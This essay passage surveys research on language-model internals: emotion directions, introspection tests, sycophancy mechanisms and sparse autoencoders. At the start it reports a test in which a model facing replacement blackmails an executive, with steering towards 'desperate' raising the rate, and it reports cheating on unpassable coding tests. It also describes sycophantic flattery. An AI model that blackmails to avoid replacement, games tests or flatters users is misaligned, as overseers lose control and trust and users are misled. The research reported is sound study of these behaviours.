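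In another test, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns that the company will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Each change in the table was about 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations.

| Steering | How often the model chose blackmail |
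|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |

The same directions affected cheating on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" direction, and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly increased it.

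It is unlikely that just any disturbance to the activations would have done this, since adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail rarer. Adding a little "angry" made it more common, but with a lot added, the model's tone became furious and it told the whole company about the affair, which lost it its leverage. The directions also changed more than the model's tone. In one transcript, the model cheated with "desperate" added, but wrote nothing that sounded desperate.

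### What the researchers mean by "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has *functional emotions*, meaning that it expresses itself and behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts cause it to do so. They stress that this doesn't imply that Claude feels anything, and that the mechanism may be very different from the one in a human brain.

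Human moods last, so a woman who has just had terrible news stays sad while she reads a cheerful sentence. But the directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers trained a separate probe to look for a lasting emotional state, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotion in them. A model can attend to earlier tokens, so it may recover an emotion when it is relevant instead of keeping it active. The researchers couldn't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed.

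The model also uses much the same directions for Claude, the user, characters in stories and speakers labelled only "Person 1" and "Person 2". It distinguishes the current speaker's emotions from the other speaker's, but the researchers found no separate set of directions for Claude.

### A state like fear, or a map of fear?

These findings fit two descriptions of the model. In the first, it has internal states that shape its behaviour much as fear or desperation shapes a person's. In the second, it has learned from human writing how emotion words relate to each other and to what people do, and it uses this knowledge for any character it writes, including Claude.

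*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) offers the best evidence for the map of emotions. Hollowell repeated the search for emotion directions in Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. As in Claude, the directions differed mainly in how pleasant the emotions are. This difference accounted for 26.7 per cent of the variation (about 27 per cent in Claude), and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72 (0.81 in Claude). Much of the pattern was already present in the numbers that represent each token before the network's first layer. A model therefore doesn't need a character of its own to arrange emotions as people do. Claude wrote the stories for this study too, so the results show how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's fiction.

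Hollowell didn't steer Gemma, but *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along emotion directions changed the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million weights. Few people would say that a model that small is ever afraid, so an effect on behaviour can't be enough to show that a model has emotions.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) also concedes that a model trained to predict human text may learn the text's rich pattern of relations among fear, anger and joy without having emotions of its own. Steering doesn't refute this, because changing the model's representation of that pattern will change what it writes even if the model only uses the representation to predict what a desperate character does next.

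Sofroniew and colleagues expect people to say that this is "just" character simulation, and reply that the model does its work by playing a character. A novelist who imagines a desperate man blackmailing somebody hurts nobody, but when a model writes an email as its character, a program may send it. This is a good reason to take the directions seriously as causes, but it doesn't show that the emotion belongs to the model any more than to the other characters it writes about.

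In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) questions the word "functional" by comparing these states with what emotions do in living things. Fear, for example, benefits an animal by helping it avoid injury. Zare similarly argues that an emotion belongs to a system only if something is at stake for that system. A robot stops when its battery is empty, whether or not it responds to a sentence saying that the battery is low. A model's internal states would be evidence that it has emotions of its own if they followed its history and circumstances in ways that the emotion concepts in its training text didn't fully explain.

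Zare proposes three tests for this:

- *Grounding.* Give an agent a budget that really runs out, such as a fixed number of calls to a tool, and compare this with merely telling it that its budget is running out. If it has something at stake, the real shortage should reorganise its planning in a way that the description does not.
- *Perturb and release.* Steer the system for some time, stop, and see whether it returns to a response that suits the situation. Any system may drift back, so the test needs a second system that behaves the same way for a different reason, for example because a prompt tells it to.
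- *History.* Let an agent with a memory go through a series of events, then check whether they still affect its reactions when nobody puts the relevant memory into its prompt.

Sofroniew and colleagues observed something close to the first test. During a long programming session, the "desperate" direction became more active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. But Claude was writing about a shortage, and the map of human emotions would connect a shortage with desperation too. An agent usually learns about a real shortage from an error message, so researchers would have to keep the wording the same in both conditions.

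Until somebody reports results from these tests, "Claude blackmailed him because it was desperate" needs correcting rather than abandoning. A representation of desperation helped cause the blackmail, and reducing that representation prevented it. The sentence goes beyond the evidence if it means that Claude was in a lasting state of its own, or that the state felt like anything.

### A wrong account of a right answer

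Asking a model how it reached an answer, as one might ask a person, can produce a false account. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The model had actually combined a rough estimate with a rule about last digits.

A model could give this answer because its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1 and none of how a network adds. It learned to explain sums from what people wrote, but learned to do them by whatever method produced the right token. The method therefore played no part in causing the explanation, which explains away the explanation as evidence of the method.

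People make similar mistakes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position had affected their choice. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation like this a *confabulation*.

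### Putting a thought into a model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the emotion study, tested whether models ever do better than this. Conversation alone can't settle the question, because a model is trained on many descriptions of what thinking is like and can imitate them. So Lindsey changed the model's internal state and checked whether its report changed too.

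To get an activation pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked it to say whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added the "bread" pattern to the model's activations during this conversation.

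A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise, the model might write about bread for no apparent reason, read its own words and infer that a thought had been injected. Asking a yes-or-no question also matters, because to answer yes the model has to register that something is out of place. If an injection makes "love" the most likely next word, a model that has begun "I am thinking about" will finish with "love" without having detected anything.

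Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective layer and strength. Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting concepts didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random patterns worked less well than real concepts, and the model noticed only 9 out of 100 even at a much higher strength.

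In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected "bread" into its activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for saying it. So the model judges whether it meant a word partly by its earlier internal state, but the reason it gives can be made up.

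### What did the model notice?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Qwen detected up to 54 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of its wrong answers, whatever the injected concept was.

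Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guess what it is. This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Even the right answers may not reflect self-knowledge, because injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to write "bread". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen named the concept far less often.

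Their other controls give some reason for caution. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that a different model had received a thought as it was to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often about its own injected thoughts, so a real effect seems to remain.

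The tendency to say yes is worse in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. It finds that in small models the usual experiment can't distinguish detecting an injected thought from a general shift towards answering yes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by asking which of ten positions received the injection. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights scored above the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

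*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress features that would otherwise make the model answer no. Largely separate mechanisms in later layers name the concept. The base model lacks this circuit and reported detecting a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In another model, whose training stages are public, the ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent.

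Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that any of this amounts to introspection. They added trials without an injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When asked whether their prompt, their internal state or neither had been manipulated, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two cases apart. The researchers couldn't run the test on Claude, because only Anthropic can change its activations.

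This shows that the models don't know where the disturbance came from, but a person can notice feeling sick without knowing the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that knowing the source of a state isn't the same as monitoring it. Their stronger objection is that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. Its reports would always be accurate, but nobody would say that it was reflecting on itself. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its own states as states, and that accurate reports alone can't show that it does.

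The evidence therefore suggests that when a model reports noticing something odd, the oddity is sometimes one of the causes of the report. By contrast, the way the model added 36 and 59 was not a cause of its account of the addition. When the model goes on to output "apple", the content of the injection is usually not a cause of that answer.

### Reports of experience

A model's statement that it feels uneasy could have either kind of cause. As with a model that says it is sad, human descriptions of feelings could account for the words, so the words are poor evidence of experience. Further training also shapes what the model says. Sofroniew and colleagues asked two versions of a model about the possibility that Anthropic would withdraw it. The version that had only learned to predict text replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. The finished version said that if it had anything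 like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

Denials are no better as evidence, because a model that has learned to say "I have no feelings" would say so whether or not it had any. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states.

Suppose researchers found that a model says "I'm afraid" only when its "afraid" direction is active, and stops saying it when they suppress that direction. The model's self-report would then pass the causal test for the functional emotion. But no experiment described so far bears on whether anything feels afraid.

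### The hard problem and the meta-problem

David Chalmers calls this further question the *hard problem* of consciousness. In 1995 he contrasted it with "easy" problems, which can be solved by finding a mechanism that performs a function, such as telling colours apart, directing attention or reporting on the brain's own states. But after explaining everything that pain does, one can apparently still ask why it hurts. Temperature seems to leave no such question, since the behaviour of molecules explains everything that heat does.

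Chalmers later named the *meta-problem*, which is to explain why people say there is a hard problem. Saying something is behaviour, so the meta-problem is one of the easy problems. For example, neuroscientists could in principle trace every cause of a woman's remark that no theory of the brain captures what red looks like to her.

*Illusionists* think that solving the meta-problem would leave nothing else to solve. Daniel Dennett long defended this view, and Keith Frankish named it. It holds that the brain's simplified representation of its own activity makes that activity seem to have private, indescribable qualities that don't exist. Illusionists accept that people are in pain and that pain matters, but deny that pain has an extra ingredient that an account of its causes and effects would leave out. In the terms used for rainbows and gnomes, they would correct "pain" and remove the ingredient.

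Many philosophers find this incredible. They say that you can be wrong about a lake, but if it seems to you that you are in agony, you are. Illusionists reply that "seems" here means only that the brain judges that it has such an experience, and that this judgment can be wrong.

The debunking argument about models has a counterpart for people. If a complete account of why people say they are conscious never mentions consciousness, they would apparently say it even if it were false. This most threatens those who think, as Chalmers is inclined to, that consciousness is something over and above physical processes. Someone who thinks that a pain is a certain brain process can answer that the account does include the pain under another description, just as a list of an aeroplane's particles includes its wings. Chalmers responds to the debunking argument by saying that we know our own experiences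 directly and don't infer them from their effects. But an illusionist will say that the brain would produce this conviction too.

The two cases still differ, because a model can copy its talk about experience from people, whereas the first people to talk about it had nobody to copy. Something in human brains must have led them to it, whether that was consciousness or a convincing illusion of it. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed keeping an AI system away from what people have written about consciousness and seeing whether it arrives at such ideas by itself. If it did, copying couldn't explain what it said. But a language model has to learn from ordinary language, which contains hints about experience throughout, even in words as common as "hurt" and "see".

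### What each side has to show

To show that a model is afraid in the way people are, someone would have to find a state that responds to the model's own situation and can't be explained by its representation of human emotions, and show that the model's reports of fear depend on that state. They would also need a reason to think that a state with this role is felt. A report of fear and a direction in the model's activations that changes its behaviour are not enough.

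Someone who is sure that the model feels nothing needs a theory of what experience requires and evidence that the model doesn't meet those requirements. Its training text alone isn't enough to support that conclusion.

Illusionists don't have to find an extra ingredient in people or in models, but they still have to explain in detail how a brain produces the conviction that there is one. They could then ask whether a language model contains anything similar. The circuit in Gemma that turns a disturbance into "yes" does a very simple kind of monitoring of the network's own state, but nothing found in it so far would lead a model to think that its states had indescribable qualities. Opponents of illusionism have to say why the explanation that discredits a model's reports doesn't also discredit ours.

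## Could descriptions of mechanism replace everyday descriptions of models?

Chemists gave up phlogiston once they had a better explanation of burning. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to provide a similar rival to explanations based on beliefs and desires. For language models, the rival would be an account of features and circuits, and it would have to predict and explain model behavior better than descriptions like "it wants to please the user".

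### Wanting to please

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of the truth. Someone who knows only that a model "wants to please" can predict that it will praise a bad poem, accept a false claim about chemistry and back down when asked "Are you sure?". They don't need access to the model's weights, which many companies keep secret.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the mechanism in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They copied activations from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the right answer at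 about layer 12, although the model doesn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. So the model takes in the user's opinion before it retrieves an answer, and the opinion then biases its choice.

In Llama, a small set of attention heads in the early layers carries the user's opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads are involved. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user gave the opinion in a later message, when the question had no lettered options, and when the user described the answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest element.

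But when the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. "It wants to please" fits both cases but gives no reason to expect two mechanisms. Someone who knew about the heads would predict that switching off the ones that carry opinions would do much less to stop the model from backing down when the user merely expresses doubt.

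Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found a similar split between agreement and flattery. They computed a direction for each behaviour from average activations, much as Anthropic's researchers did for emotions, and steered the model along it. Steering towards agreement with false claims hardly changed how often the model praised the user or agreed with true claims.

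These results leave open whether something in the model corresponds to wanting to please. A waiter who wants a large tip may smile at his customers and agree with them. Numbing his face would stop the smiling but not the agreeing, and he would still want the tip. To find out whether a model has such a common cause, researchers would have to look for an earlier state that affects both behaviours. The common cause could also lie outside the model, in training that rewards answers people like.

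The mechanism also differs between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained separate probes to recognise when a model gives in about facts and when it gives in about opinions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes for Gemma-3-12B scored 0.93 and 0.98 on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on, and 0.87 and 0.91 on the other kind. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored just over 0.9 on the kind they were trained on, but only 0.61 and 0.70 on the other.

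In Llama, sycophancy looks like Kim's jade, one word for two things, and we can learn little about one kind from evidence about the other. Knowing this helped the researchers reduce sycophancy about opinions to 7 per cent by steering Llama with two separate directions, compared with 14 per cent when they used a single combined direction.

Some differences barely show in what a model writes. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three modes of sycophancy. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8 per cent of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the activations from layer 14 onwards.

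The everyday description is more useful for predicting roughly what an unfamiliar model will do with a new prompt, while the account of attention heads and activation directions is better for predicting what happens when somebody alters the model. The two could also predict different behaviour in some cases. For example, a person who wants to please will contradict a customer who hates yes-men. If a model kept agreeing with a user who hated yes-men, "it is biased towards any answer the user states" would describe it better than "it wants to please".

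### How much can current methods explain?

Descriptions of mechanism could fully replace everyday descriptions only if they covered most of what models do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study that found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning rhymes, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate how much their method covers. They trained 30 million features to imitate part of the model, then traced which features influenced which.

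In one successful case, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A weaker, direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed, so the account through Texas is incomplete even in this simple case.

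"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (March 2025) reported that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The method took the model's attention patterns as given, though Kamath and colleagues' later work on yellow bananas began to explain them. Its diagrams also include "error nodes", which stand for activity that the features miss and nobody can interpret.

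Tools like this build on the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary. It describes each pattern of activation x as a sum of a few of them:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error.

The d's are the directions, and the f's, nearly all of them zero, give the strength of each.

A dictionary can have a small error without containing the directions the model uses. Suppose a model records how far east and how far north something is. A dictionary containing only "north-east" and "north-west" could describe a point one square east and three north with zero error, as two diagonal moves north-east and one north-west, but it would contain neither of the model's own directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested for this using artificial data in which the researchers knew the true features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about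 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that if the autoencoders captured a model's real concepts, they should help with some practical task. The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by new *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

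An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect at this task. A probe that could use only one dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. A probe that used everything the dictionary could reconstruct also did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that what the dictionary failed to reconstruct contained information needed for the task.

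Neel Nanda, a member of the team, said in an exchange with Samuel Marks that this was only one of the reasons. He added that other practical tests had failed, the dictionaries had known flaws such as missing features, and most of the few successes seemed contrived. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that on several tasks where dictionaries had looked promising, simpler methods could match them. Smith and colleagues still think dictionaries are useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. In their project, a dictionary quickly exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples that a probe could have exploited.

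Marks, who works at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe generalize to new kinds of request, so the test couldn't show whether a dictionary was complete. Another commenter suggested that the dictionary might contain a concept of the model's own, "schmarmful", which overlaps almost entirely with "harmful". It would match human labels slightly less well, but it might better predict which requests the model will refuse. Predicting refusals would be a fairer test of whether a model's own categories can work better than ours, because it compares them with what the model does rather than with what people call harmful.

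### Starting from the top

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the disappointing results were to be expected. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that language models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't forecast by tracking molecules.

They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If it captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model.

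This is a good argument against expecting one complete explanation that people can understand, but it counts at least as much against everyday descriptions such as "it wants to please", which are even shorter. It also doesn't rule out understanding a single behaviour, since a short account of how a model adds can be right even if no short account explains how it writes essays.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which finds a pattern across many neurons that is associated with a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens it. The work on steering sycophancy is very similar. So researchers can study models from the top down and still look inside them, but they usually take their first categories from everyday language, and these may be the wrong ones. The single combined direction for sycophancy in Llama worked, but a researcher who stopped there would not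 have learned that two directions work better.

Lindsey and colleagues defend working from the bottom up because the hardest step is often thinking of the right hypothesis. They found that Claude plans its rhymes, for example, because their method didn't require them to guess this in advance. They regard simpler top-down methods as complementary, especially for testing hypotheses.

Other defenders of mechanism also expect to combine levels of explanation. Lee Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review of the field's open problems includes both working out what a given component does and finding the components that do a given job. Iwan Williams and colleagues, who argue that the field needs philosophy, expect explanations at several levels to fit together. This is close to Patricia Churchland's view that psychology and neuroscience would correct each other. Based on the evidence about sycophancy,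 researchers will most likely keep the word "sycophancy" but divide what it covers, as biologists did with "gene".

### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish believing from accepting. They want researchers to study behaviour in many settings before looking for mechanisms. In this they follow a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who complained that their field had become preoccupied with circuits. Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone who studied only an ostrich feather would discover that flight exists.

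A more detailed example concerns fish that find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had studied this response using signals that covered the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and realised that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

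Friedman and Duede suggest varying a language model's prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. They describe a 2025 study in which Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. Both the models' stated opinions and their choices shifted after they had debated a topic or read about it.

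Friedman and Duede rightly point out that one can report this result without saying that the models believe anything. But the experimenters used the everyday idea that beliefs guide action to choose which behaviours to compare, and it is hard to see why anyone would have paired the opinion with the cutlery without it.

The research on sycophancy partly supports putting behaviour first. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied what models wrote and distinguished agreeing with a stated opinion from backing down when asked "Are you sure?", so Chen and colleagues knew to look for separate mechanisms. But someone who studied only the text would probably have missed much of the difference between Jain and colleagues' three modes. Friedman and Duede also accept that a finding in one setting may not hold in another, and that models may behave differently when they detect a test.

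### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the proposal closest to Churchland's. They think people and machines have different concepts, so familiar words will mislead us about models. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a new name to remind researchers that it probably differs from the human concept of sentiment.

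Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass us. But people can learn at least some machine concepts. Researchers have extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

Hewitt and colleagues teach a model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training prompt contains the word and comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts the numbers until the model favours the preferred answers. The rest of the model doesn't change, so it responds to prompts without the word as it did before.

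They tried this with three words on a Gemma model:

- *Length.* The model never produced answers of the long lengths they asked for in plain English. With a new word in place of "ensure", it often did.
- *Variety.* Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the model nearly always chose 5 or 7. After 100 guesses, it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having hit a randomly chosen target, while random guessing would reach 69 per cent after ten. A new word for variety made its guesses much more varied.
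- *Quality.* The model scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on its highest and lowest choices. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, the model gave the results an average of 3.8. When they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good, the average was 3.2, and one request for a tiramisu recipe produced a refusal.

Only the word for quality was meant to teach people something about the model, and it made a modest difference. People learned from it that Gemma tends to give refusals low scores, which is easy to say in plain English.

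Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with seven new words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They also asked Gemma-3-4B what each word meant, and had another model turn its replies into a short description. They then replaced the new word in the prompt with either the description or a one-word synonym that Gemma had suggested. In the table, 0 per cent is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100 per cent is behaviour that matches the training examples.

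| Intended effect | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Shorter answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, which weakens the claim that existing vocabulary isn't enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim anticipated this reply. They accept that any concept may be describable at length, but say that repeating the description would be like defining "house" every time one mentioned a house. That is a good reason to coin a word, but it makes new words convenient rather than necessary. Most of these seven concepts were also human ones already, so it isn't surprising that English could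 describe them.

A better test used a concept that English has no word for: answers that a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than it assigns a reference answer. With a new word for this concept, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers fit it, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead. For concepts that are easy to express in English, "short" and "containing more numbers", examples worked at least as well as new words. So new words seem most useful for concepts that people don't already have a word for.

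In these experiments, the new words add to everyday language without removing any of it, and they depend on it. The word for quality appeared in requests beginning "Give me a response you think is", which work because the model can already handle ordinary English. The new words also describe kinds of answer, not the steps that produce an answer, so they aren't the kind of replacement Churchland had in mind.

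Researchers have since used invented words as tools for training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) teaches a model a word for a bad trait, then uses that word as the whole system prompt while training on examples of the trait. This is meant to make the model associate the trait with the word instead of adopting it generally. Developers remove the word before releasing the model. The method depends on the model connecting the word with the trait, and people can use it without learning a new concept.

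### What mistakes does each vocabulary invite?

Everyday descriptions encourage people to expect that behaviours with one name have one cause. A company that trains its model to stop accepting false claims may assume that the model will also flatter people less, because both behaviours are called sycophancy. The evidence suggests that it may not, so the company would have to test for flattery separately.

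An invented word can control a model without helping anyone understand it. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to make Gemma answer in one sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of that word, it suggested "lack". Asking it to "Give me a lack answer" then cut its average answer from 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never seen the trained word, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models therefore treat "lack" as something like "brief", and a person relying on its dictionary meaning would not have predicted either result.

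Descriptions of mechanism usually still use everyday words as labels. Researchers often name a neuron or feature after the examples that activate it most, and the label may not fit other examples. AI Frontiers cites a 2021 study in which a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers tried a different set of texts. A neat diagram of labelled features can also seem more complete than it is. Lindsey and colleagues warn that examining a model and finding nothing dangerous would be only weak evidence of safety, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed something dangerous.
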